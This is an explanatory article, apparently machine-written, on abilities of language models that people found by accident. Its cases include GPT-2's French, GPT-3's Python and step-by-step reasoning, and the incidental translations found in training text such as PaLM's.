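# Language model capabilities discovered by accident

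## What does it mean to discover a capability by accident?

A language model is a neural network that computes how likely each possible continuation of a text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on language models. Several times since 2019, the people who build and use these models have found that one could do something nobody had built it to do. GPT-3, which the American company OpenAI announced in 2020, could write simple computer programs. People discovered only months after it came into public use that it also did better on hard problems when users asked it to write out its reasoning.

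A capability is a kind of task that a model can perform under some reasonable conditions, whether or not anyone has tried it. A model can therefore have a capability long before anyone knows about it. Accidental discovery means learning of a capability through ordinary use or through a test of something else.

### How developers build and test a language model

A model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Its parameters are the numbers inside the network that training adjusts, and a model's size is usually measured by how many it has. GPT-3 has 175 billion parameters, up from 1.5 billion in its predecessor, GPT-2.

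Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts each token in a huge body of text, much of it from the web, using the tokens before it. An algorithm then adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token more probable. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) trained eight models of different sizes on 300 billion tokens each for *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3.

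Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as instructions paired with good answers. Developers of current models also add a long stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the algorithm strengthens whatever behaviour earned good feedback. Microsoft AI (2026) writes in a report on its model MAI-Thinking-1 that the earlier stages supply "broad predictive competence and knowledge" but leave open how the model should behave or solve long tasks. The company then uses reinforcement learning to train for both directly, with one specialist model for scientific and mathematical reasoning, one for coding and tool use, and one for helpfulness and safety.

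A prompt is the text that a user gives the finished model, and it does not change the model's parameters. A zero-shot prompt contains an instruction but no worked examples. A few-shot prompt also includes worked examples, typically 10 to 100 in the GPT-3 tests.

To measure a model, researchers run it on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, introduced one called HumanEval, which has 164 hand-written Python problems. Each comes with unit tests, short checks that run the model's program and compare its output with the right one. The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems that the model solves at the first attempt, while pass@k counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts works. The two can be far apart. Codex, a GPT model that OpenAI fine-tuned on public code, solved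 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. To estimate pass@k without too much noise, Chen and colleagues generate n attempts per problem (200 in their case), count the c correct ones, and average this quantity over the problems:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to pick k attempts out of n, so the formula gives the chance that at least one of k randomly picked attempts works. For k = 1, this chance is c/n.

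### Why a finished model can surprise its makers

Pretraining adjusts a model to reduce a single number, the loss, which measures how badly it predicts text and doesn't specify any skill. Nolfi (2023), in *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models*, argues that models acquire skills indirectly, because accurate prediction requires them. For example, it is easier to predict what a character in a story will say next if the model separates what has happened from what the character knows. A falling loss shows that prediction is improving, but not which new skills account for it.

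Researchers also couldn't identify the early models' skills by inspecting their parameters. Bowman (2023), in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, wrote that no technique then existed for satisfactorily showing what knowledge or reasoning a model uses to produce an output. Researchers therefore had to rely on testing, which covers only what people think to test. Tamkin, Brundage and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models*, summarised an October 2020 meeting where researchers from OpenAI, Stanford and other universities discussed GPT-3. One participant said that the model takes arbitrary inputs, which makes it "a priori impossible to anticipate all potential behaviors". Some participants also noted that the training text included data tables and computer code along with prose.

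OpenAI does not seem to have thought it knew everything GPT-3 could do. It gave selected outsiders early access because it wanted their help exploring the model's capabilities, according to *OpenAI's new language generator GPT-3 is shockingly good*, a July 2020 article in MIT Technology Review. In *How Large Language Models Will Transform Science, Society, and AI*, an account of the same workshop written for Stanford, Lynch (2021) expected future users to find more capabilities.

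### Predictable overall, unpredictable in detail

Bowman compares a laboratory that pays for a larger model to someone "buying a mystery box", because it can be confident of getting valuable new capabilities but can say little about which ones. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022), from the AI company Anthropic, attributes this combination to four features of large models: smooth general scaling, abrupt specific scaling, open-ended inputs and open-ended outputs.

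Smooth general scaling means that the loss falls in a regular way as developers add parameters, training text and computing power in the right proportions. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found that the loss follows a power law in each of the three quantities, with some trends spanning more than seven orders of magnitude. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, give the form that researchers use most widely, here with simpler letters:

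loss = E + A/Nᵃ + B/Dᵇ

N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of training data, and E is the loss that would remain if both were unlimited. Researchers fit E, A, B, a and b to the results of training runs. The exponents a and b are small, so each doubling of model size or data lowers the loss by only a few percent, according to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026). Chen and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.13 for models they had fine-tuned on code, which means the loss fell by about 9% with each doubling of the parameters.

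Performance can be forecast even when gains are small. Bowman reports that OpenAI predicted a key overall measure of GPT-4's performance from small models that together took about 0.1% of the final model's resources. But scaling laws are fitted to data, and they can fail outside the range of that data. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats a scaling law as a local empirical model rather than a universal theorem, because the slope can differ from one regime to another. Careless experiments can also hide a scaling law. Lourie and colleagues saw no law when they tried only 4 training configurations for each size of small model, but they got an accurate one with 256.

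Researchers can forecast a model's loss without being able to forecast its skills. In abrupt specific scaling, performance on a single task can stay flat over a wide range of model sizes and then rise sharply. Ganguli and colleagues explain that this can happen while the overall loss falls smoothly, because any one task is "a tiny slice" of the model's output distribution, the probabilities it assigns to all the text it might produce. If one token in a million of the test text were the answer to a sum, a model could go from always wrong to always right on those tokens and its average loss would barely move. They compare this to the weather, where a single day is harder to predict than a seasonal average.

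The comparison shows that jumps and smooth laws are compatible, but not why a particular skill jumps at a particular size. Ganguli and colleagues say this is unclear. From their experience, they thought that jumps occur in a minority of tasks but are not especially rare.

Forecasts for single tasks have improved since then. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) presents a learned predictor that forecasts accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of about 2%. But it partly extrapolates from measured accuracies, so it can't help with a task that nobody has thought to run. Lourie and colleagues cite earlier work in which as few as 39% of tasks scaled reliably. They also rely on a more reassuring result, that models with the same loss, trained on the same data, end up with the same capabilities, even when those are hard to predict. If that holds generally, the loss determines what a model trained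 on given data can do, but knowing the loss isn't enough to identify those capabilities.

The next feature is that a model accepts any text on any subject, so whole areas of competence can stay hidden until somebody happens to supply the input that brings them out. Larger models tend to be harder to characterise. The makers of the video game AI Dungeon fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing, but players found that the right inputs could get it to discuss any topic, which gave them a back door to the full model.

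In their own experiment, Ganguli and colleagues gave language models short descriptions of criminal defendants and asked whether each person would reoffend. They chose this use because they oppose it. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS, a risk-scoring algorithm. Neither was very accurate, and the model's racial bias was similar to or worse than that of COMPAS. But nobody had built the model for this task, and without the experiment nobody would have known that it came so close to a purpose-built tool.

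Open-ended outputs add another difficulty. The same input can produce varied and surprising answers, so one answer is weak evidence of what the model would usually do. When Ganguli and colleagues asked an assistant model to tell them something offensive, it listed offences by other AI systems and got the details wrong.

Capabilities are probably discovered by accident mainly because language models accept open-ended inputs. Abilities would go unnoticed for this reason even if every skill improved smoothly and predictably with model size.

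### Three meanings of "unexpected"

People often call an ability unexpected without saying what they mean. The word can mean that no part of the training was designed to produce the ability (untargeted), that the results of smaller models gave no sign of it (unpredicted), or that nobody knew of it until someone supplied the right input (unnoticed). These are easy to confuse because they often occur together, but they can also occur separately.

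GPT-3's ability to add three-digit numbers was unpredicted, but it was not discovered by accident. Ganguli and colleagues point out that models with fewer than 6 billion parameters got less than 1% of the sums right, while the full model got 80%. Brown and colleagues had picked arithmetic as one of their tests and ran it on the whole range of model sizes, so they could see the ability as soon as it appeared.

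GPT-3's ability to write Python was untargeted, and it came as a surprise. Chen and colleagues recall that the model could write simple programs although it was "not explicitly trained for code generation", and the programmer John Carmack, whom MIT Technology Review quoted at the time, called the discovery "almost accidental". The training text did, however, include code. Showing that the ability arrived suddenly would require scores from smaller models on the same programming tasks, since the surprise alone is not evidence of that.

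Step-by-step reasoning is a clear case of an ability that went unnoticed. According to Bowman, people discovered it in GPT-3 only several months after the model's broad release. Until then, they had lacked a suitable prompt. A simple one can work, such as "Let's think step by step", which the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) gives as an example.

Few-shot learning is harder to classify. Bowman lists it as another ability that people appear to have discovered only after training GPT-3. But Brown and colleagues write that they trained the model to test the hypothesis that learning from examples in the prompt would improve strongly with scale. They thought this plausible because each earlier increase in model size had brought improvements and the loss seemed to fall smoothly with scale. The two accounts are consistent if the developers expected the general ability but did not know which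 practical tasks it would be good enough for. In that case, they expected few-shot learning even though it was untargeted, since GPT-3 was trained only to predict the next token.

By that standard almost everything GPT-3 could do was untargeted, so the label does not distinguish much. It is more informative for current models, whose developers do train for particular skills, but it has also become hard to check. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, report that Anthropic's model became strikingly good at computer security although the company "did not explicitly train" it for this. They attribute the skill to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. Beren (2026), in *Thoughts On Claude Mythos*, doubts that general progress was the main cause and suspects explicit reinforcement learning. Anthropic's account deserves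 more weight because the company knows what it trained the model on. Still, "explicitly" leaves room for training on closely related tasks, and outsiders have little evidence to check this with, because developers no longer generally disclose their training techniques, as Bowman observed as early as 2023.

Some cases would also remain ambiguous even with better disclosure. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) points to recent studies in which later training often brings out capabilities already latent in the model. If a developer fine-tunes for an ability that pretraining had mostly produced, whether that ability counts as targeted depends partly on how the term is defined.

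These distinctions leave three questions. Which abilities did people find by accident, and did later checks support the claims? Are any of these abilities emergent, or do they only look that way because of how researchers measured them? If an ability can go unnoticed until someone tries the right input, how can anyone deliberately search for the ones not yet found?

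## Which abilities were found by accident, and how well did the claims hold up?

OpenAI filtered non-English web pages out of GPT-2's training data, but in 2019 its researchers found that the model could still translate a little French. This is one of the best-documented early surprises because they then searched the training text for a possible source of the ability.

### GPT-2 and French

In *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, Radford, Wu and colleagues (2019) asked whether a model would pick up tasks that people happen to demonstrate in ordinary writing. For example, someone who quotes a French sentence and then explains it in English has demonstrated translation, and a model that can translate will predict the explanation better. The researchers were encouraged by another group's earlier observation that a model trained to write Wikipedia articles had also learned to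 translate names between languages.

GPT-2's training set, WebText, contained about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, from pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. To test translation, the researchers gave GPT-2 several English sentences, each followed by an equals sign and its French translation. They then added a new English sentence and another equals sign, and took the first sentence the model produced as the translation.

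GPT-2 translated poorly. BLEU, a standard measure of machine translation, scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how much its wording overlaps with a human translation. GPT-2 scored 5 when translating into French, slightly worse than replacing each word with its match from an automatically built dictionary. It scored 11.5 when translating into English, where its strong command of English helped. That beat several earlier systems that had learned without pairs of translated sentences, but the best system of that kind scored 33.5.

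Radford and colleagues were surprised that GPT-2 could translate French at all, because they had filtered non-English pages out of its training data, WebText. They ran a language detector over WebText and found about 10 megabytes of French, or 0.025% of the data. Earlier work on learning translation without sentence pairs had typically used about 500 times as much French. Some of the French in WebText came with a translation. For example, one news report quoted a political candidate's French post and then gave its meaning in English.

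GPT-2 had seen some French, including a few worked translations, and the surprise was that so little was enough for it to translate. A stricter check would be to remove the remaining French, retrain the model and see whether it can still translate. The discovery was only partly accidental, because Radford and colleagues tested translation on purpose but had not meant to include French in the training data.

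People disagreed about how much the result mattered. In the interview *Improving AI* (Amodei and Midha, 2023), Dario Amodei, who worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, calls the translation "terrible". But he recalls that he and his colleagues were amazed that the model could pick up the pattern from a handful of examples. They expected it to improve with scale, while others saw only a bot that translated badly.

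The improvement came with the next model, GPT-3. Participants in the workshop that Lynch summarised noted that it could translate from English to French with few or no examples, and some were surprised that scale alone had produced such abilities. OpenAI's first tests may have understated these abilities. Gwern Branwen's *GPT 3*, a long online collection of experiments with the model, cites a 2021 study by Reynolds and McDonell on translation from French. In that study, OpenAI's prompt with ten examples did worse than a prompt with no examples that only labelled the two sentences "French" and "English".

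GPT-2's summaries also looked better than they were. Radford and colleagues added "TL;DR:", internet shorthand for "too long; didn't read", to the end of news articles, and the model then wrote something like a summary. The hint raised its average score on a standard measure of word overlap from 15.0 to 21.4, but three sentences picked at random from the article scored 21.0. The model also got details wrong, such as how many cars were in a crash. Radford and colleagues concluded that its performance without task-specific training was far from usable in practice.

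### GPT-3 and computer programs

Chen and colleagues recall that early experiments with Python docstrings revealed GPT-3's unplanned ability to program. A docstring is a short description, usually in plain English, that a programmer puts at the top of a function to explain what it does. In public code, the rest of the function normally comes next, so training a model to predict text can also teach it to write functions from their descriptions.

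Amodei says GPT-3's ability to write Python really surprised him, because the conventional wisdom was that such models couldn't reason at all. OpenAI had made no special effort to collect code, but the team found that perhaps 0.1% to 1% of the data it had scraped from the web was Python. Amodei accepts that the model could have memorised much of what it wrote, but says it could also handle new situations and write programs that nobody had put on GitHub, the main website for sharing code. He was recalling this three years later, and he gives no figures for how often the model did it.

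HumanEval is a better check on memorisation. Chen and colleagues wrote its problems by hand because public code already contained solutions to many existing programming exercises. GPT-3 solved none of the HumanEval problems.

| Model | Parameters | Code in its training | HumanEval problems solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 12 billion | no special code training | 0% |
| GPT-Neo | 2.7 billion | 8% of the training text | 6.4% |
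| GPT-J | 6 billion | 8% of the training text | 11.6% |
| Codex | 300 million | fine-tuned on Python | 13.2% |
| Codex | 12 billion | fine-tuned on Python | 28.8% |
| Codex-S | 12 billion | further fine-tuned on correct functions | 37.7% |

The early reports could still be right despite the score of zero, because the first demonstrations involved simple programs and the people who shared them could pick the ones that worked. The model that scored zero may not have been the full GPT-3, either. Chen and colleagues call it GPT-3 in their summary, but the model in their detailed results has 12 billion parameters, while the full GPT-3 has 175 billion. The full model might have solved a few problems. John Carmack's description at the time, that GPT-3 could "sort of" write code, was about right.

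The amount of code in training seems to have mattered more than size. GPT-J had half as many parameters as the 12-billion-parameter GPT model, and GPT-Neo had fewer still, yet both solved some problems. Their developers had trained them on the Pile, a public collection of text that includes code from GitHub. Even a Codex model with 300 million parameters did slightly better than GPT-J. The models also differ in other ways, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

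Codex was trained on far more code than GPT-3. Lynch puts GPT-3's training set at 570 gigabytes. If Amodei's estimate applies to the whole set, it included between 0.6 and 6 gigabytes of Python. For Codex, Chen and colleagues collected code from 54 million public software projects and had 159 gigabytes of Python after filtering.

OpenAI's researchers expected Codex to benefit from starting as a GPT model that already knew a lot of English, because its instructions would be in English. To their surprise, it learned faster than a model trained on code from scratch but ended up no better. They suggest that the code dataset may have been so large that the head start no longer mattered. GPT-3's accidental coding skill therefore seems to have contributed little to Codex directly, and to have mattered more as a sign of what deliberate training could achieve. Amodei reasoned at the time that if the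 model did so well with so little Python and so little effort, OpenAI could improve the skill enormously by adding more.

### Web pages from a description

In July 2020 the web developer Sharif Shameem posted a demonstration on Twitter of GPT-3 building web pages from plain descriptions. According to Business Insider, he typed a request for the Google logo, a search box and two light grey buttons, and the program produced a copy of Google's home page. Branwen describes other demonstrations by Shameem, including a row of five buttons with random colours and numbers, and a very simple to-do list. These used JSX, a notation for building web pages in JavaScript. Branwen writes that the code often worked or needed only small fixes.

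Sources seem to disagree about how much help the model had. Business Insider reports that Shameem trained his tool, Debuild, on code samples from sites such as GitHub and Stack Overflow. If so, GPT-3 may not have had the skill before that training. But Branwen, who was using the same early-access service, writes that OpenAI did not yet let customers train the model, and that nearly all the demonstrations on the page came from GPT-3 without further training. Perhaps Shameem put the code samples in his prompts, or perhaps Business Insider was describing a later version of Debuild. Branwen's account fits the first demonstrations better because it describes what users could do with GPT-3 at the time.

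Viral demonstrations are also weak evidence of how often a model succeeds. Branwen, unusually, gives figures for poetry. It took 50 to 100 GPT-2 poems to find one worth showing, but three to five from GPT-3 once the prompt was right. Nobody seems to have kept a similar count for the web pages.

At a conference in February 2023, Amodei said that while training GPT-3, OpenAI found abilities it had not anticipated, such as speaking Italian and programming in Python (De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku, 2023, *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails*, The Washington Post). It learned only after release, from a user's tweet, that the model could also make websites in JavaScript. He did not name the user, but the description fits Shameem. Amodei concluded that a developer has to "deploy it to a million people" to discover some of the things a model can do.

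His own examples support only part of this. OpenAI's staff found the Italian and Python abilities themselves, without a million users. The Italian was also less surprising than it sounds, since GPT-2 had already learned some French from very little text. The website demonstration came when only selected people had access to GPT-3. The variety of users may have mattered more than their number, since a web developer was more likely than a language researcher to ask the model for a button.

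### Reasoning step by step

Step-by-step reasoning is the case that best fits Amodei's remark, since users found it and the developers apparently had not. Branwen gives the history in *NN Inner Monologue*. OpenAI had found GPT-3 bad at most simple multiplication. In July 2020, people using the model directly or playing AI Dungeon found that it could do better if they set up a conversation with a fictional character and had the character work through the problem one step at a time.

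Getting GPT-3 to perform a task could take a lot of work. In one early experiment, the LessWrong post *you can probably amplify gpt3 directly* used AI Dungeon to get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers. The method was recursive, repeating the same small operation on an ever shorter list. At first the model failed to explain the first step properly, but it recovered after further prompting. The user then ran two separate conversations, one in which GPT-3 picked out the first number in the list and another in which it kept a running total. It could handle simple additions but struggled with large ones, and in a full run the user had to ask again twice because the model gave no answer.

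Other users were interested but cautious. One tried the opening question in AI Dungeon and got a muddled reply. Another warned that the most impressive examples would tend to be those where it was hardest to tell how much the human had contributed. That concern was fair here, because the original user had divided the problem into parts and carried results from one conversation to the other. The experiment showed that GPT-3 could follow small steps with help, but it was weak evidence that the model could plan them.

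Branwen uses a simple calculation to explain why small steps help. Suppose a problem takes n steps, the model gets each one right with probability P, and any mistake ruins the answer. The chance of a correct answer is then

Pⁿ

A model that gets each step right 90% of the time solves a five-step problem about 59% of the time. With 99% accuracy on each step, it solves the problem 95% of the time. Making each step easier can therefore make the final answer much more likely to be right.

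Branwen also speculates that GPT-3 didn't work this way by default because it imitates ordinary text, in which people rarely show all their working. On this account, the model usually answers immediately, even though it has no separate memory for intermediate results and has to write them down and read them back.

Several groups later rediscovered the technique, and the best-known academic version came from Google. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) wrote eight example problems by hand, each with its working and answer. One was about a man who has 5 tennis balls and buys two cans of 3. The solution works out that the cans hold 6 balls, then adds 5 and 6 to get 11. The model then had to solve new problems without anyone breaking them into steps for it, which made this a much better test than the AI Dungeon experiments.

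Wei and colleagues tested five families of models on five sets of mathematical word problems, as well as on common-sense questions and puzzles with symbols. Showing the working more than doubled the scores of the largest GPT and PaLM models on GSM8K, the set where the models had done worst. The largest PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, beat the previous best result with only the eight examples. That earlier result came from a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned for the task and combined with a second model that checked its answers.

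The technique helped only models with roughly 100 billion parameters or more. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical reasoning and often did worse than when they answered directly. On one-step problems, the technique made little difference and sometimes lowered the score.

Wei and colleagues then tried to find out why it worked. To test whether the extra text helped simply by giving the model more computation before it answered, they had it write dots instead of the working, with as many dots as there were characters in the equation needed to solve the problem. It did about as well as when it answered directly. The result was similar when the working came after the answer, which suggests that the examples were not just helping the model use relevant knowledge. Writing only an equation didn't help much on GSM8K either, although it did help on problems with one or two steps. The benefit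 seems to have come from working through the problem in words before answering.

To check that the result did not depend on one person's way of writing, two other members of the team wrote their own solutions to the same eight problems. All the versions clearly beat direct answering, though some did better than others. Examples taken at random from the GSM8K training set also clearly beat direct answering.

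Finally, Wei and colleagues read some of the working produced by LaMDA, another Google model. In 50 cases where the answer was correct, the reasoning was sound in all but two, where the model had reached the right answer by coincidence. In another 50 cases where the answer was wrong, 46% of the solutions were almost right, with a slip such as a calculation error or a missing step. The rest had serious errors of understanding or coherence. Sound working doesn't prove that the model used it to reach the answer, and they say that how the model arrives at an answer is an open question.

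The players' discovery held up well, at least for large models. The 2022 results do not show exactly how good the original GPT-3 was at this, because the GPT models in the study were probably later versions that OpenAI had fine-tuned to follow instructions. But the gains also appeared in Google's models, so they did not depend on OpenAI's training.

The players' part in this has since become better known. *'inner monologue (AI)' directory*, a reading list on Branwen's website, includes a 2026 article by Reisner called "How 4chan Gamers Accidentally Invented AI Reasoning" (4chan is an internet forum). "Invented" is a little too strong, because researchers had been training models to write out intermediate steps since at least 2017, as Wei and colleagues point out. The players found that a model could already do this without such training.

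People had found this skill by accident, but developers soon began training models for it on purpose, as also happened with programming. Branwen writes that by 2023 it had become standard to train models on step-by-step solutions that other models had written.

### Google's Bengali claim

On 16 April 2023 the American television programme *60 Minutes* broadcast a report on Google's AI research. Virtualization Review's *'Emergent Abilities'* quotes the part that attracted the most attention. The presenter, Scott Pelley, said that one Google program had adapted by itself after someone prompted it in Bengali, a language "which it was not trained to know". James Manyika, a Google executive, said that after very little prompting in Bengali the model could "translate all of Bengali".

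Manyika and Pelley made different claims. Manyika described how little prompting the model needed, and in the quoted remarks he did not say that its training text contained no Bengali. Pelley did say that the model had not been trained to know the language, but that could mean either that Google had not set out to teach it Bengali or that its training text contained none. In the first case, Bengali would be an ordinary untargeted ability, like GPT-2's French. The model would have learned a language from almost nothing only in the second case.

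The second reading is very hard to believe. A short prompt contains few words, so a model can't learn from it what thousands of other Bengali words mean. If the model could translate Bengali in general after a few prompts, it must have learned most of the vocabulary earlier, from its training text. The prompts would then have shown the model which language to use.

GPT-2 also shows that a developer's intentions are a poor guide to what a model's training data contains. Radford and colleagues removed non-English pages, but when they searched the training text, they still found 10 megabytes of French. A claim that a model has taught itself a new language needs at least that much checking, and neither Pelley nor Manyika mentioned any in the remarks that Virtualization Review quotes.

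### Skill at finding security flaws

At the 2023 conference, Amodei also warned that a company could make a model that was very good at cyberattacks without knowing it, according to The Washington Post. Claude Mythos Preview's security skill is a similar case, since Amodei's company, Anthropic, says it did not explicitly train the model for this skill. But Anthropic had tested for the skill and knew that the model had it.

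The origin of this skill is harder to check than that of GPT-2's French or GPT-3's Python. For those skills, the developers could estimate how much of the training text was relevant. A model like Mythos is also trained with reinforcement learning, so a count of security articles or code samples would miss part of its training. Anthropic would also need to say how many of the model's practice tasks involved finding or fixing faults in software.

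## Why can models trained mostly on English work in other languages?

Researchers have found two reasons why models trained mostly on English work in other languages. The first is incidental data, which here means foreign sentences and translations that nobody meant to include in the training set. The second is shared representation, which means that sentences with the same meaning in different languages produce similar activity inside the model, so much of what it learns from English text carries over to other languages. The origin of translation is easier to trace than that of most skills, because researchers can search a training set for foreign text, remove it and train a new model without it.

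### Foreign text in English collections

In *Language Contamination Helps Explain the Cross-lingual Capabilities of English Pretrained Models*, Blevins and Zettlemoyer (2022) searched six text collections used to train English models. They ran a language classifier on every line of five collections and on a sample of the largest, C4. All six contained text in other languages, ranging from about 300,000 tokens to 406 million. The share was tiny, but even less than 1% of a large collection can be hundreds of millions of tokens.

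Filtering does not remove all non-English text. C4's makers used a classifier to exclude it, but a good deal still got through. Collections taken from the web had a higher share of non-English text than Wikipedia, which human editors maintain. These estimates are rough. When Blevins and Zettlemoyer read 200 of the lines flagged as non-English in each collection, most were correctly flagged, but in a collection of stories more than a quarter were English.

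They then tested English models in about 50 languages. One test was part-of-speech tagging, or labelling each word as a noun, a verb and so on. For RoBERTa, an English model from 2019, accuracy in a language was correlated with the amount of text in that language in the training data, with a rank correlation of 0.59 for the smaller version and 0.67 for the larger one. A language's similarity to English mattered less. The correlation with the amount of text was weaker for BERT and T5, probably in part because they replace many non-Latin characters with a placeholder. Even so, T5 beat a deliberately multilingual model at tagging German and Portuguese.

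A correlation doesn't prove that the foreign text caused the ability. As with GPT-2's French, a stricter test would be to remove that text and retrain the model. Blevins and Zettlemoyer thought removing all of it was nearly impossible at full scale, because classifiers make mistakes and nobody can read that much text. Other researchers have since approximated this test by removing most of the foreign or mixed-language text from smaller training sets.

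### Thirty million translations in PaLM's training text

Google's PaLM could translate between English and many other languages although nobody had deliberately trained it on translations. In *Searching for Needles in a Haystack*, Briakou, Cherry and Foster (2023) searched PaLM's 780 billion tokens of training text for translations. They use the term "incidental bilingualism" for a model's unintended exposure to text that has two languages side by side.

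Briakou and colleagues split the training text into instances, each a whole document or a piece of one up to 2,048 tokens long. They used a tagger to label the language of every token, and counted an instance as bilingual if it had at least two unbroken runs of text in different languages, one of them English. They found that 1.4% of instances were bilingual. They read 100 of the English-French ones and found that 20 contained translations. Another 20 had related content, such as a summary or paraphrase in the other language. In 55, the text in the two languages was unrelated, often because a web page happened to contain both, and the other 5 were errors.

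To find the translations automatically, the researchers split each bilingual instance into sentences and sorted these by language. They used a second model to turn every sentence into a vector, a list of numbers, so that translations end up close together. They then matched each sentence in the instance's less common language with the closest sentence in the other language, kept the pair if the two were close enough, and discarded doubtful pairs using rules about length and language. They found at least one pair in 0.34% of instances, and more than 30 million pairs in total, linking English with 44 languages. The true number must be higher, because the method misses translated words and phrases, and translations between two languages other than English.

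The pairs were also useful as training data. Briakou and colleagues trained an ordinary translation system on 3.3 million of the French pairs, and it scored 37.3 BLEU. A system trained on the same number of pairs from a standard translation dataset scored 38.1.

BLEU compares sequences of one to four words. If pₙ is the share of n-word sequences in the machine's translation that also occur in the human one, then

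BLEU = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

where B lowers the score of translations that are too short. A related measure, chrF, compares sequences of characters, usually up to six. P is the share of the machine translation's sequences that occur in the human one, and R is the share of the human translation's sequences that occur in the machine's. The usual version gives more weight to R:

chrF = 100 × 5PR / (4P + R)

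Unlike BLEU, chrF gives some credit for a word with the right stem but the wrong ending, which matters in languages where words have many endings. Briakou and colleagues use BLEU for translation into English and chrF for translation out of it, so their scores for the two directions are not comparable.

To see whether the pairs mattered, they trained smaller versions of PaLM with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They removed the instances with translation pairs, then all other bilingual text, and finally everything that wasn't English. Each time, they replaced what they removed with other text to keep the total the same. The table gives BLEU scores for translating French, German, Spanish and Italian into English with no examples in the prompt.

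| Training text | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Full mixture | 12.5 | 24.0 |
| No translation pairs | 5.1 | 22.2 |
| No bilingual text | 3.9 | 22.4 |
| English only | 1.1 | 17.3 |

Text with translation pairs made up only 0.5% of the mixture, but removing it lowered the smaller model's score by 7.4 points, which was well over half. The larger model lost 1.8 points, or 3.0 when the prompt included five examples, seemingly because it made better use of weaker evidence. Even the English-only version could translate a little, though only from languages in the Latin alphabet, where it could rely on similar words and on foreign text the tagger had missed.

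English-only training did make the model much worse at writing in other languages. With five examples in the prompt, the 8-billion-parameter model scored 47.7 chrF when translating into the same four languages, while the English-only version scored 25.8. A model can apparently guess much of a French sentence's meaning from its resemblance to English, but it needs French text to learn to write French.

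The translation pairs also led to a better way of prompting the full PaLM. Researchers usually label the sentences in a translation prompt with the English names of the languages, such as "French:", but web pages often use each language's own name, as in "Français:". When Briakou and colleagues used these names in prompts with no examples, the average quality of translations out of English rose from 31.1 to 45.0 chrF, mainly because PaLM answered in the right language 97% of the time, up from 69%. With five examples in the prompt, the choice of label made no difference, presumably because the examples already showed which language to use. Earlier tests had therefore underestimated how well PaLM could translate without examples.

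### Training without mixed-language documents

*The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (Shao, Tang and colleagues, January 2026) tested whether mixed-language text matters for more than translation. The researchers combined 60 billion tokens each of French, German and Spanish with 60 billion in English. They used a language classifier and then a large language model to find documents that mixed English with the other language, which made up about 2% of the text.

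Of these documents, 14% were parallel, with the same content in both languages. Typical examples were theses with two abstracts, dictionary entries and Airbnb listings. Another 72% were code-switching documents, which used the two languages for different but related content, such as forum discussions where people wrote in both. In the remaining 14%, the content in the two languages was unrelated.

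Shao and colleagues trained models with 1.35 billion parameters from scratch, with and without the mixed documents. Without them, the average translation score fell from 22.3 to 9.8 BLEU, a drop of 56%. Putting back only the parallel documents, about 0.3% of the text, raised it to 20.2, while putting back only the code-switching documents raised it to 12.4. (The scores they list for the six translation directions average slightly more than this, 10.3 without mixed documents, but the pattern is the same.)

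They conclude that code-switching contributes very little. That fits the results for German, where it made almost no difference, but not for Spanish, where it nearly doubled the score for translation into English, from 8.3 to 16.0. The French score improved too. Some code-switched documents quote foreign phrases or terms and may explain them nearby, so the category could include a few short translations.

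In a sample of 1,000 translations from English to German, the models trained without mixed documents answered in German only 44% of the time, compared with 87% for the models trained on everything, even though the prompt contained five examples. Most of their other answers were in English. When they did write German, their translations were much worse, scoring 7.7 BLEU against 17.4. They usually kept the general meaning of a sentence but lost details. One translation left out that students should receive a grant "immediately", and another changed a man's kids to his family.

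Performance on understanding and reasoning hardly changed. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, the German score was 34.8% with mixed documents and 35.0% without. In question answering across languages, the score fell from 30.4% to 27.5% on a test where the model reads a passage in one language and answers in another, but rose slightly on a second test.

The stable scores are weaker evidence than they look. On some tests the models scored close to chance, so their scores had little room to fall. For example, they got around 50% when they had to say whether two sentences meant the same thing. Also, half of the training text was in the foreign language, so a model could have learned to reason in German from German text. The experiment shows that these skills don't depend on mixed documents, but not that they carried over from English.

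Models also seem to need continued exposure to parallel text to keep their ability to translate. *Just Go Parallel* (2025) reports that models given all their parallel text at the start of training had completely lost this ability by later checkpoints.

### What different languages have in common inside a model

The evidence for the other explanation, shared representation, comes from looking inside models. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer updates a vector, and a final step turns the last vector into probabilities for the next token. *Do Llamas Work in English?* (Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) used a technique called the logit lens, which applies this final step after each intermediate layer to see which word the model would have produced at that point.

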